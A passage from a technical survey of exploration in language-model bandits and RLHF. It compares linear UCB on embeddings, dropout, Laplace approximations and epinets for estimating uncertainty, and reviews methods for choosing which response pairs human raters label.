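Even the clear win may not come from understanding the text. Under the published formula, playing the film automatically is the best action unless the description is very negative, so an agent that always plays it could get almost zero regret. A single action is also always best under the odd–even and polynomial rewards, and nearly always best under the reward with sines and exponentials. Regret of 150 or more is surprisingly high for such easy problems, so the code may differ from the formulas.

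The results also don't show whether the spread affected exploration, because Berdica and colleagues only used $\beta = 1$ and had no run with $\beta = 0$, which would have used the mean prediction alone. They don't report whether the spread shrinks as the data for an arm grows.

### Linear bandits on text embeddings

The more useful comparison is with a bandit that never asks a language model to predict anything. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Linear UCB then learns a separate linear reward function for each arm. For a text with embedding $x$, arm $a$ scores

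$$\hat\theta_a^\top x + \alpha\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1} x}, \qquad A_a = I + \sum_{s:\,a_s = a} x_s x_s^\top,$$

where $\hat\theta_a$ contains the arm's estimated weights and the sum runs over the earlier texts for which the agent chose that arm. The square root measures epistemic uncertainty directly. If the agent has chosen an arm $n$ times for the same text, with an embedding of length 1, the bonus is $\alpha/\sqrt{n+1}$. That is $0.58\alpha$ after two tries and $0.10\alpha$ after 100. For a text unlike any that the agent has tried with this arm, the bonus stays close to $\alpha$.

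Berdica and colleagues compared this with language-model agents on two classification datasets. Banking77 contains bank customers' questions with 77 possible labels, some of them similar, such as a declined card payment and a declined cash withdrawal. TREC contains general questions with either 6 broad labels or 50 narrow ones. The agent picks a label and learns only whether it was right. The language models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

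Linear UCB on embeddings often matched or beat the language-model agents, particularly where the labels had similar meanings. The joint version of LLMP-UCB was competitive when there were 6 labels but did much worse than both ordinary LLMP-UCB and direct choice on Banking77. It was also the slowest method, probably because it writes out a score for every label. Across all their experiments, Berdica and colleagues conclude that numerical bandits on embeddings match or exceed the accuracy of language-model methods at a fraction of the cost.

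LLMP-UCB requires much more computation than linear UCB. With 77 labels and five answers per label, it would need 385 predictions for one customer's question. Linear UCB needs one pass through an embedding model with about 110 million parameters, plus 77 small matrix calculations. Berdica and colleagues put the difference in running time at orders of magnitude.

The embeddings came from a model trained on biomedical papers, so one better suited to banking might do even better. On the other hand, a language model might learn faster than linear UCB, which starts without knowing what any label means and has 768 weights to learn for each of the 77 labels. The plots don't show which learned faster, because they draw each numerical bandit as a horizontal line beside the language models' learning curves. The two language models are also small by current standards, and a larger one might be more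 accurate, though it would cost more.

### When is a language model worth using?

Berdica and colleagues propose testing whether texts with nearby embeddings call for the same action. If they do, a linear bandit can learn the reward. But the bandit will struggle if a single "not" reverses the right action while hardly changing the embedding, and a language model may then be worth its cost.

The first of the test's two steps is to judge in advance what the reward depends on. If it depends on a judgment about the text that similarity can't capture, Berdica and colleagues strongly advise using a language model. If it depends only on numerical or structural relationships, even non-linear ones, they consider a numerical bandit sufficient.

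The second step, for unclear cases, is to run linear UCB on embeddings of different sizes, from 2 numbers to 768, and check where its accuracy levels off. If linear UCB comes close to the language model's accuracy with a small or medium embedding, the language model isn't justified. Matryoshka embeddings make this convenient because they are trained to stay usable when cut to their first few numbers, so one embedding can be cut to any length. In the experiments, larger embeddings slowed learning but raised final accuracy.

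Berdica and colleagues describe the size of the embedding as a control on exploration. A larger embedding does have more directions in which the bonus can stay high. But small embeddings have a low ceiling for another reason, which is that cutting an embedding discards information that exploration cannot recover.

Much of the evidence for the first step comes from the film test, where the readability-and-sentiment reward is a doubtful example of semantic judgment. The second step is more convincing because it measures performance on the task itself, but it needs the language model's accuracy for comparison, so someone has to run the compute-heavy language-model method at least once. It is easy to run only when the correct labels are already known. In a live system, the agent sees the reward only for the action it takes, so testing each size could mean a separate period of mistakes with real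 customers. Berdica and colleagues also derived the test from the same datasets and didn't try it on new ones.

*LLM-PriorCB* uses a language model only to set the starting point for linear UCB. Its exploration bonus comes from the linear model rather than from the spread of the language model's answers.

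## Uncertainty computed from a model's internal features

Berdica and colleagues ran linear UCB on text embeddings and computed the exploration bonus with a formula, so they didn't need to sample a language model's answers. The same approach works with a language model's internal features. Before a model outputs a word, it turns the text so far into a long list of numbers called the last hidden state, and a small added layer can learn to predict rewards from that list.

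### The comment-moderation bandit

Felicioni and colleagues tested this in 2024 on their comment-moderation task with GPT-2, which was already an old model. A linear layer turns GPT-2's 768 final features into predicted rewards for publishing a comment and for withholding it. Withholding always earns 0.5. Publishing earns 1 if the comment is harmless and −0.5 if it is toxic, so publishing is better when the chance of toxicity is below one in three.

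Comments arrive in batches of 32. After each batch, the agent trains the whole network on the rewards it has just received, with a penalty for moving the weights far from their previous values. A run lasts 100 batches, or 3,200 comments.

Suppose the network predicts an average reward of 0.4 for publishing sarcastic comments, but only 10% of them are toxic, so the true average is 0.85. A greedy moderator withholds every sarcastic comment and receives the predicted reward of 0.5 each time. Because it never publishes one, it never observes a reward that contradicts the 0.4 estimate, and it keeps losing an average of 0.35 per sarcastic comment.

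Text gives a greedy agent one advantage that it lacks with plain buttons. If it publishes other comments whose features resemble those of sarcastic ones, the results can also raise its prediction for sarcasm. A greedy moderator therefore gets stuck in some runs but not in others. In an earlier version of the paper, Felicioni and colleagues plotted all 20 runs and found that some greedy runs went well while others ended with very high regret.

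Thompson sampling would avoid this problem, but it requires sampling from a posterior over GPT-2's 124 million weights. Felicioni and colleagues compared three ways to approximate that posterior.

### Dropout

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units during training, which discourages the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. After training, all the units normally stay on. If dropout is left on when the agent chooses an action, each pass through the network uses a different random subset of units, which the agent can treat as a draw from a posterior. This requires no extra computation, since each decision still takes one pass. Felicioni and colleagues kept the 10% dropout rate from GPT-2's original training.

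The weakness of dropout is that its rate doesn't depend on the amount of data. Suppose a toy network stores the predicted reward of each arm in the running example as a single weight of 0.5. With 10% dropout, the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.17 for both arms, whereas the exact posterior has 0.05 for arm A and 0.22 for arm B. In a deep network, training can shrink the spread where data is plentiful, because a network that gives erratic predictions under dropout fits its data worse, but nothing guarantees that the spread shrinks by the right amount. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that dropout can approximate the posterior very poorly.

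### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from the trained weights $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$, which minimise the training loss $\mathcal{L}$, and measures how sharply the loss rises around them. It replaces the posterior with a normal distribution,

$$P(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}) \approx \mathcal{N}\big(\theta_{\text{MAP}},\,H^{-1}\big), \qquad H = \nabla^2\mathcal{L}\,\big|_{\theta_{\text{MAP}}}.$$

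The Hessian matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. The data constrain the weights tightly in directions of high curvature, because a small change there makes the fit much worse. In directions where the loss is nearly flat, the weights could plausibly be far from their fitted values.

In the toy network with one weight per arm, this gives standard deviations close to the exact values. If the reward noise and the prior both have a standard deviation of 0.5, an arm with $n$ pulls has curvature $4(n+1)$. The standard deviation of the weight is then 0.29 for arm B and 0.05 for arm A.

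For GPT-2 the full Hessian would have about 15 quadrillion entries. Felicioni and colleagues used several shortcuts:

- **Adding up batches.** The curvature from all earlier batches is stored, and the agent adds only that of the newest batch.
- **Keeping the diagonal.** The agent stores one curvature value per weight, which it estimates by summing squared gradients of the predictions, $\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum(\nabla f_\theta)^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance.
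- **Using only the last layer.** The agent computes the full Hessian, but just for the roughly 1,500 weights of the new linear layer, and holds the rest of the network fixed when it draws a sample.

The diagonal version treats the weights as independent, which can misdirect exploration. If two features have a correlation of 0.9 in past data, their combined effect can be estimated well, but their separate effects cannot. The diagonal version then understates the variance by a factor of about five for a new comment with only one of the features, and overstates it by a factor of nearly two for a comment with both.

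The last-layer version keeps these correlations. For a single batch with normally distributed noise, it is exactly Bayesian linear regression on the network's features. Over many batches it is only approximate, because training changes the features while the stored curvature was computed from the old ones.

### Epinets

An epinet, which learns its uncertainty with a small extra network, belongs to a wider class that Osband, Wen and their co-authors call epistemic neural networks. These networks take an input $x$ and an epistemic index $z$, a random number or vector drawn from a fixed distribution. Variation in the output $f_\theta(x,z)$ as $z$ changes represents uncertainty that more data could resolve. If the output is the same for every $z$, any remaining uncertainty counts as aleatoric.

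The index lets the network make joint predictions, which ordinary networks handle badly. In the running example, each arm has a 0.5 chance of success on the next pull. An ordinary network would multiply 0.5 by 0.5 to get a 0.25 chance of two successes in a row for each arm. The correct figures are 0.252 for A and 0.30 for B, because a first success on B is evidence that B is a good arm. The excess over 0.25 equals the epistemic variance. Osband and colleagues prove that a network can predict single outcomes almost perfectly and still support decisions no better than random guessing, but that good joint predictions are enough for near-optimal decisions.

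An epinet adds this ability to an existing network:

$$f(x,z) = \underbrace{\mu(x)}_{\text{base network}} + \underbrace{\sigma^{L}(\phi(x),z)}_{\text{learned}} + \underbrace{\sigma^{P}(\phi(x),z)}_{\text{fixed}}.$$

Here $\phi(x)$ stands for features of the base network, such as its last hidden layer. The fixed part has random weights that are never trained, so at first the predictions vary with $z$ everywhere. With training, the learned part comes to cancel this variation where there is data, but not elsewhere. The epinet's training signal doesn't reach the base network's features. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) applies the design to bandits. The agent draws one $z$ and takes the action with the highest output for that $z$.

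The main attraction of an epinet is that many draws need only one pass through the large network. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset, an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 separately trained networks, using less computation than two of them. Felicioni and colleagues used an epinet with one hidden layer of 256 units and an index of 32 numbers. Epistemic networks have also been attached to larger reward models that select which responses human raters compare.

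### Which approximation worked best

Felicioni and colleagues turned four collections of text into moderation tasks, treating negative film reviews as "toxic" in one of them. They ran each method 20 times per task. Their graphs show average regret, measured against a moderator who always knows the right action. The table gives each method's result relative to the greedy agent. It also gives the average regret per comment of withholding everything, which is calculated from the rewards and the share of toxic texts.

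| Task | Toxic share | Regret if all withheld | Dropout | Diagonal Laplace | Epinet | Last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 36% | 0.32 | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lowest |
| Film reviews | 50% | 0.25 | Similar | Similar | Lower | Lowest |
| Offensive tweets | 33% | 0.33 | Similar | Lower | Lower | Lowest |
| Hateful tweets | 42% | 0.29 | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lowest |

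Last-layer Laplace also had the lowest regret on the hateful tweets with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. According to the paper's introduction, every Thompson sampling method consistently beat the greedy agent, but the film-review results don't support that for dropout or diagonal Laplace.

The ranking agrees with older work on smaller networks. *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) compared many approximate posteriors on contextual bandits and found that Bayesian linear regression on a network's last layer was robust and easy to tune. Dropout helped a lot on some tasks but couldn't solve artificial problems designed to need extensive exploration.

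Tuning may have helped the Laplace methods somewhat. Felicioni and colleagues tried 25 settings for each Laplace method and three for each of the other methods, all on the toxic comments task. Among the settings that performed about equally well, they chose the ones that explored most. Last-layer Laplace still performed best on three other tasks, where they hadn't tuned it.

More importantly, the experiment has no epsilon-greedy agent. A moderator that published 5% of comments at random would also learn that sarcasm is mostly harmless. The results show that exploration helps, but not how much of the gain comes from exploring where epistemic uncertainty is high. Last-layer Laplace outperformed dropout, which suggests that the quality of the uncertainty estimate matters, though the two methods may also differ in how much they explore overall.

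Pre-training mattered too. A greedy agent built on a small transformer with random starting weights always got stuck on a poor action.

### The same posteriors on newer models

GPT-2 was trained with dropout, but developers of large models now usually leave it out, because a model that sees its training text only once hardly overfits. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) found that models of up to 1.4 billion parameters did better when trained without dropout. To estimate such a model's uncertainty with dropout, an agent's developers have to introduce it during fine-tuning, which gives the network much less training in which to adapt to it.

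*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared posteriors for Qwen3 models trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the model and trains small matrices added to some of its layers, so the posterior covers only those matrices. In one test, on active learning, the model had to pick which of four formulas matched a graph. It started with 10 labelled examples, and in each round it chose 10 more to be labelled and was retrained from scratch.

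Every Bayesian method except Laplace gave better probabilities than ordinary fine-tuning in this test. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that Laplace failed because there were too few examples to estimate the curvature well. Their Laplace method also needed far more memory than the others as models grew. It approximates the Hessian of adapters throughout the network, so its failure doesn't contradict the success of using exact curvature on one small layer.

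However, the comparison changed both the model and the rule for choosing examples. The Bayesian methods chose examples by expected information gain, the rule of Houlsby and colleagues, while the ordinary models chose by total entropy. Either better predictions from the same examples or a better choice of examples could explain the result. In a separate test on a fixed dataset, the advantage of the Bayesian methods shrank as the training set grew, which one would expect of epistemic uncertainty.

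*Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Menet, Terzić and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a language model so that its probability of generating a candidate approaches the posterior probability that this candidate is the best. Sampling from the model is then a form of Thompson sampling that doesn't require a posterior over weights or a search through all the candidates for the highest score.

### LinUCB

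*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) introduced LinUCB, the original version of the linear UCB rule, to pick stories for visitors to Yahoo's front page. In a test on logged visits, LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that did not use information about the visitor.

The rule assumes that each arm's expected reward is a linear function of the features. If this holds and the rewards are independent given the features, setting $\alpha = 1+\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2}$ ensures that the true expected reward differs from the estimate by at most the bonus with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is about 2.4, though Li and colleagues note that smaller values may yield more reward in practice. In Bayesian terms, the bonus is $\alpha$ times the posterior standard deviation of the arm's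 expected reward.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OLIVIA*, apply LinUCB to an agent that uses software tools. The agent follows the ReAct pattern, in which a language model writes a short thought, chooses an action, sees the result and repeats. OLIVIA leaves the language model frozen and takes over the choice of tool:

1. The model writes its thought, and OLIVIA reads the last hidden state $u$ just before the name of the next tool would appear.
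2. Each available tool $a$ gets the score
$$\hat\theta_a^\top u + \alpha\sqrt{u^\top A_a^{-1}u}, \qquad \hat\theta_a = A_a^{-1}b_a.$$
3. The agent uses the tool with the highest score and receives a reward $r$ of 1 if that tool was correct and 0 otherwise.
4. For that tool only, OLIVIA adds $uu^\top$ to $A_a$ and $ru$ to $b_a$.

The first term of the score predicts how likely the tool is to be right in this situation, and the second is the usual exploration bonus. $A_a$ starts as the identity matrix and $b_a$ as the average embedding of the words in the tool's name, so a tool whose name fits the situation should start with a higher score.

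This starting score fades faster when $u$ is longer. If $u$ has length 1, one try reduces the bonus in that situation from $\alpha$ to $0.71\alpha$. If $u$ has length 50 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, one try reduces the bonus from 5 to 0.1 and the influence of the name by a factor of 2,500. The agent would then tend to try every tool once and trust the first result. Yu and colleagues don't mention rescaling the hidden states.

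### How much OLIVIA gained

Yu and colleagues tested OLIVIA on four tool-use benchmarks with two small models, averaging results over three random task orders. They scored tool choices by F1, which combines the share of chosen tools that were correct with the share of correct tools that were chosen. CLIN is an agent that keeps written notes and revises them after each task.

| Model and benchmark | ReAct | CLIN | OLIVIA |
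|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ToolBench | 0.520 | 0.553 | 0.585 |
| Qwen3-4B, TaskBench | 0.174 | 0.211 | 0.205 |
| Qwen3-4B, TaskBench-MM | 0.162 | 0.170 | 0.178 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 0.272 | 0.307 | 0.366 |
| Mistral-7B, ToolBench | 0.386 | 0.394 | 0.420 |
| Mistral-7B, TaskBench | 0.178 | 0.193 | 0.208 |
| Mistral-7B, TaskBench-MM | 0.146 | 0.127 | 0.207 |
| Mistral-7B, BFCL | 0.281 | 0.324 | 0.352 |

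OLIVIA beat plain ReAct in every comparison, by 0.016 to 0.094, and lost to CLIN in only one. But it also had better feedback. Its reward comes from the benchmark's list of correct tools, which a deployed agent would rarely have. After each choice, OLIVIA learns whether that choice was on the list, in time to adjust its later choices in the same task. ReAct does not learn from feedback, and CLIN updates its notes only after a task ends. In simulations with linear rewards, Yu and colleagues found that OLIVIA made the best choice 98% of the time with a reward after every step, but only 36% of the time with a single reward at the end.

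An example from ToolBench shows how slowly the agent can learn. When it was asked early on to create a short web link for a company event, it chose six tools for finding films and videos. When the same task came up more than 900 tasks later, the agent's first three choices were still film tools, but the next three were correct. The early choices suggest that the tools' names gave little guidance at the start.

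The effect of the exploration bonus is unclear. The paper states that a moderate $\alpha$ works best, but the table it cites compares only types of reward. The paper also doesn't explain its "Bandit" baseline, which did worse than ReAct on every benchmark. A run with $\alpha = 0$ would show whether OLIVIA gains from exploring or only from learning which tools are correct.

### What the methods require

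All of these methods need access to the model's internals. Dropout and most forms of the Laplace approximation need the weights, while an epinet or LinUCB needs only the hidden states. A company that offers its model only through a text interface provides neither.

These methods also need regular updates. Felicioni and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 50 passes over each new batch, and a run took 30 to 45 minutes on one powerful graphics processor. OLIVIA's updates take much less computation and don't train the network, but it needs a large matrix for each tool. Mistral-7B's hidden states have 4,096 numbers, so each matrix has nearly 17 million entries, and the matrices for 100 tools would take up almost 7 gigabytes at standard precision.

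### When the features don't suit the task

A bonus computed from fixed features measures uncertainty about the weights on those features, not whether the features contain the information the agent needs. Suppose that insults and jokes between friends are equally common, use the same words, and produce the same hidden state. If 60% of the insults and 10% of the jokes are toxic, then 35% of these comments are toxic overall, and the average reward for publishing one is 0.475. After enough examples, the agent is almost certain of this average and withholds both kinds, losing an average reward of 0.35 on each joke.

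The linear model treats the difference between the two kinds as aleatoric noise, although better features would account for it. LinUCB's regret guarantee doesn't apply here because it assumes rewards are linear in the features.

OLIVIA can't recover from this, since its features never change. An epinet can combine the features in more complicated ways, but it can't separate two comments whose features are identical. Dropout and diagonal Laplace vary the weights that produce the features, so they can capture some uncertainty about the features, but they are cruder approximations. Felicioni and colleagues acknowledge that last-layer Laplace can reduce exploration because it treats these weights as fixed when computing uncertainty. All of their network's weights keep training, so it can still learn to tell the two kinds of comment apart, but only if the agent publishes enough of both. The last-layer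 posterior gives the agent no reason to do so.

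## Choosing which responses to show human raters

A comment moderator learns the reward of each comment it publishes, but developers who train a chatbot on human feedback usually learn only which of two responses to the same prompt a rater thinks is better. Each comparison takes a person's time, so it would help to request the ones that resolve the most epistemic uncertainty.

### Labels that compare two responses

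Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three steps:

1. The language model, also called the policy, generates two responses to a prompt, and a rater picks one.
2. Developers fit a reward model, which gives each response a number, to many such choices.
3. Further training makes the policy more likely to produce responses with a high predicted reward.

The reward model nearly always relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a rater prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ depends only on the difference in their rewards:

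$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}.$$

A difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning.

In the simplest version, the rater sees two responses sampled from the policy. The learner could instead generate many responses and choose which two to show, which makes collecting labels an active-learning problem.

Suppose an ensemble of reward models predicts which response a rater will prefer in each of two pairs. For one pair, every member gives each response a 50% chance. For the other, half the members give the first response a 90% chance and half give it 10%. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, but a label for the first pair is a coin flip, while a label for the second is strong evidence against half the members. The epistemic variance is 0 for the first pair and 0.16 for the second.

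*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) distinguishes between live users and hired annotators as sources of feedback. Live users should get good answers even while the system is learning from them, which makes choosing responses a bandit problem. Hired annotators can safely see bad answers, so the learner can focus on responses whose ratings will be informative.

### Information-directed sampling

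Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, proposed a rule that weighs the two against each other. Let $\Delta(\pi)$ be the expected regret in the current round if the agent picks its action with probabilities $\pi$. Let $g(\pi)$ be the expected information gain about *which action is best*. Information-directed sampling chooses the probabilities that minimise

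$$\frac{\Delta(\pi)^2}{g(\pi)},$$

which is roughly the price of a bit of useful information.

In the running example, arms A and B have the same average reward, so pulling either has the same expected regret. One more pull of B gives about 0.1 bits of information about which arm is better, while one more pull of A gives about 0.0002 bits. Information-directed sampling therefore always pulls B, whereas Thompson sampling pulls it half the time.

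The rule can also choose an action that is certainly not the best. In Russo and Van Roy's 11-armed bandit, on which Thompson sampling failed in Arumugam and Griffiths' experiments, the rule chooses the informative arm because it has the lowest ratio of squared expected regret to information gained. Pulling that arm has an expected regret of 0.85 and gives 3.3 bits, for a ratio of 0.22. Pulling any other arm has an expected regret of 0.90 and gives 0.47 bits, for a ratio of 1.7.

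An agent that values information about everything can waste effort. In another of their examples, a shop can show a customer any number of products, so showing all of them is always best. An agent with a large enough bonus for learning the customer's full ranking would hide the favourite product to find out which comes second. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (2025) proves a regret bound for RLHF algorithms that add expected reward to information about the whole environment, the kind of sum that leads to the wrong choice in the shop example when the information bonus is large enough.

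### Choosing pairs for a fixed language model

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari et al., 2024) compared ways of choosing pairs of responses while leaving the language model, Gemini Nano, unchanged. For each prompt, the model wrote 100 candidate responses and the agent picked two to show a simulated rater. After every 32 labels, the agent updated its reward model. In tests, the agent returned whichever of 100 candidates had the highest predicted reward.

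They tried four ways to pick the pair:

- **Passive exploration** takes two random responses.
- **Boltzmann exploration** favours responses with a high predicted reward and uses no estimate of uncertainty.
- **Infomax** takes the pair with the highest variance in predicted choice probability across an ensemble of 10 small networks.
- **Double Thompson sampling** draws one member of the ensemble and takes its favourite response, then draws further members until one has a different favourite.

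Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about a tenth as many labels to match what passive exploration achieved with 30,000. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind, possibly because it uses labels on responses already known to be poor.

One prompt illustrates how the ensemble helped. The simulated rater preferred one of two responses 57.5% of the time, and both Boltzmann exploration and double Thompson sampling at times predicted the wrong winner. But the ensemble's confidence interval still included the right answer, and double Thompson sampling eventually corrected its prediction, while Boltzmann exploration did not.

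The language model never changed, so better training of the policy can't explain these gains. Keeping the model fixed also limited how much the agent could improve, since it could only choose among responses that Gemini Nano produced.

### Updating the policy as labels arrive

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, removed that limit. Their team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts, with one label per prompt. They compared four algorithms:

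| Algorithm | When the policy changes | Which pair gets a label |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | After all labels are in | Two random responses from the initial policy |
| Periodic RLHF | After every 25,600 labels, retraining from the start | Two random responses from the latest policy |
| Online RLHF | After every 64 labels | Two random responses out of 16 from the current policy |
| Information-directed exploration | After every 64 labels | The two responses out of 16 with the most uncertain outcome |

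The last algorithm measures uncertainty with an epistemic neural network, whose predictions vary with a random index to represent what it hasn't learned. The reward model turns a prompt and response into a list of features, from which a small network estimates the reward. Asghari and colleagues added 100 "prior" networks with fixed random weights and 100 "differential" networks that train on the labels. Each of the 100 ensemble members combines one prior network with one differential network, like the fixed and learned parts of an epinet. The added networks increase the number of parameters by less than 5%.

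For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. The algorithm requests a label for the pair that maximises

$$\operatorname{Var}_z\big[P(y \succ y' \mid z)\big],$$

where $z$ picks out a member of the ensemble. A label is a 0-or-1 outcome, so this is exactly the epistemic term in the law of total variance. Despite its name, the algorithm does not follow Russo and Van Roy's rule. It ignores regret and measures information about the next label instead of about which response is best, so it is essentially the infomax rule from 2024.

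One prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The rule selected the answers "positive" and "Neutral." for comparison. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a label for that pair would reveal little more than a preference in wording. Asghari and colleagues generated this example before training the reward model on any labels, so it shows only that the untrained ensemble disagrees more about responses that differ in meaning.

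### How much came from choosing the pairs?

Asghari and colleagues found that information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels matched the win rate of offline RLHF with 200,000. Win rate is the average probability that their simulated rater prefers the trained policy's response to the initial policy's.

Uncertainty explains only part of the tenfold saving. Online RLHF, which shows raters random pairs, also did much better than offline RLHF. It collects labels on responses from the current policy, so the labels stay relevant as the policy improves. It also trains the policy on the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards out of 16, while offline RLHF uses random pairs.

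Online RLHF also needs a small fix that has nothing to do with exploration. Normally the update raises or lowers the probability of a response in proportion to $P(y \succ y') - \tfrac12$. With this signal, performance eventually collapsed. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge:

$$P(y \succ y') - \tfrac12 + \epsilon.$$

If one response has a 70% chance of winning, the signals for the two responses are normally +0.20 and −0.20. A nudge of 0.05, for example, would change them to +0.25 and −0.15. The nudge prevented the collapse. Lowering the learning rate or using an earlier copy of the policy also prevented it, but gave worse results.

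The fairest test of uncertainty-guided selection is therefore the comparison with online RLHF, which has the same nudge and update schedule. Information-directed exploration outperformed online RLHF too. Asghari and colleagues report the saving in labels only relative to offline RLHF, so the tenfold figure should not be attributed to the choice of pairs alone. The results for periodic RLHF don't help separate the sources of the saving either, because it produces its first new policy after 25,600 labels, which is more than the number used in the headline comparison.

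They also did not include double Thompson sampling, which had beaten the variance rule in 2024. The variance rule may work better when the policy keeps improving, because fewer of the 16 responses are obviously bad, but only a direct comparison could confirm this.

### Simulated raters and the thousandfold projection

A simulator provided the preference labels in these experiments instead of human raters. It used a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback, to assign a reward to each response in a pair. It then chose between the two responses at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. This makes the labels noisy, but the noise has exactly the form that the learner assumes. The same simulator evaluated the final policies, so a policy that learned to exploit its quirks would get high scores. Asghari and colleagues argue that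 the simulator's preferences are complex enough to be a realistic test because the reward model is much larger than the 9-billion-parameter models that learn from it.

The paper also projects that a million labels with the efficient method would match a billion with offline RLHF, a thousandfold reduction. This projection extrapolates from curves with two fitted parameters each. A million labels is five times the largest number in the experiment, and a billion is 5,000 times that number. The tenfold and thousandfold figures together imply that each doubling of labels for the efficient method matches about a 4.5-fold increase for offline RLHF. If it matched only a threefold increase, the reduction at a million labels would be about 100-fold.

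### When optimism compares the wrong responses

UCB explores through optimism, and several RLHF algorithms are designed to do the same. As *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) describes, they train the reward model to fit the labels but also give it a bonus if the best policy under its rewards would score highly. This inflates uncertain rewards and draws the policy towards uncertain responses.

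*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves that this can fail badly, because a label only reveals the difference between two rewards. One of these algorithms, VPO, measures optimism relative to a fixed baseline policy and draws both responses from the current policy. Suppose there are three possible responses, one good and two equally poor, and the baseline usually gives the good one. If the first comparison is between the two poor ones, the labels don't show how either compares with the good one. The optimistic fit then rates at least one poor response as far above the good one as the reward scale allows. The policy almost stops generating the good response, and further comparisons between the poor ones can't correct the mistake.

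There is at least a 16% chance that this lasts for about $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model. Regret grows linearly throughout. If $r_{\max}/\beta$ is 10, that is about 11,000 rounds, and if it is 20, over 240 million.

Comparing each new response with one from a fixed reference model doesn't solve the problem. If the reference model nearly always gives terrible responses, the new response nearly always wins, and the labels provide little information about which of the good responses is best. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy, so that the responses used for comparison improve too. They prove that regret grows at most in proportion to $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, with no exponential dependence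 on the reward scale. For $\beta = 0.01$, a realistic value, this is close to $\sqrt T$. The proof covers a bandit with a fixed set of responses and no prompts.

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) argues that these bonuses can also fail to be optimistic, and *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that they are hard to estimate from limited data.

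The variance rule partly avoids VPO's mistake because it scores the pair rather than each response separately. After enough comparisons between the two poor responses, a pair that included the good one would have a higher variance than the pair of poor ones. But no selection rule can pick the good response unless it is among the 16 candidates, and it rarely will be if the policy almost never writes it.

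### Pairs for the reward model and pairs for the policy

The best pair to label is not always the best pair to train the policy on. For a given amount of uncertainty about the reward difference, the variance rule favours pairs with similar predicted rewards. If the predicted difference is 0, give or take 1, the choice probability ranges from 27% to 73%. If the predicted difference is 4, give or take 1, it ranges only from 95% to 99%. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) goes further and treats near-ties as the most informative comparisons.

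In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found that such pairs can be poor training data. They used an ensemble reward model to choose between responses from 30 language models, and another language model to judge them. They then used the labelled pairs to train a separate reward model and to fine-tune a language model by direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't need a reward model. The table shows improvements over the starting model. For the fine-tuned model, these are averaged over four benchmarks.

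| How the pair was chosen | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Large Qwen model against small one | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Infomax was worse than random choice for fine-tuning, and its small lead on the reward model is within the noise. Double Thompson sampling often paired two strong responses, which gave DPO little contrast to learn from. Melikidze and colleagues propose two methods for choosing pairs with a large gap in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling pairs the best response under one draw with the worst under another, and DeltaUCB takes the pair with the largest plausible gap. But always pairing a large Qwen model's response with a small one's worked at least as well for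 DPO, without uncertainty estimates or labels. So the gap seems to matter more than exploration for DPO, although the fixed pairing produced a much worse reward model.

This need not conflict with the results of Asghari and colleagues. Their algorithm trains the reward model on uncertain pairs, but trains the policy mostly on pairs with a large predicted gap.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) got a negative result for a different reason in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They selected prompts by the entropy of the policy's responses, then took the pairs with the largest implied reward gap. In online DPO with models of up to 7 billion parameters, this did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and it made each cycle take about 20 times as long. Entropy measures how varied the responses are. A prompt for a poem has high entropy even if the learner can predict exactly what raters like,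 so the experiment is weak evidence about whether selecting by epistemic uncertainty helps.

### An ensemble of policies

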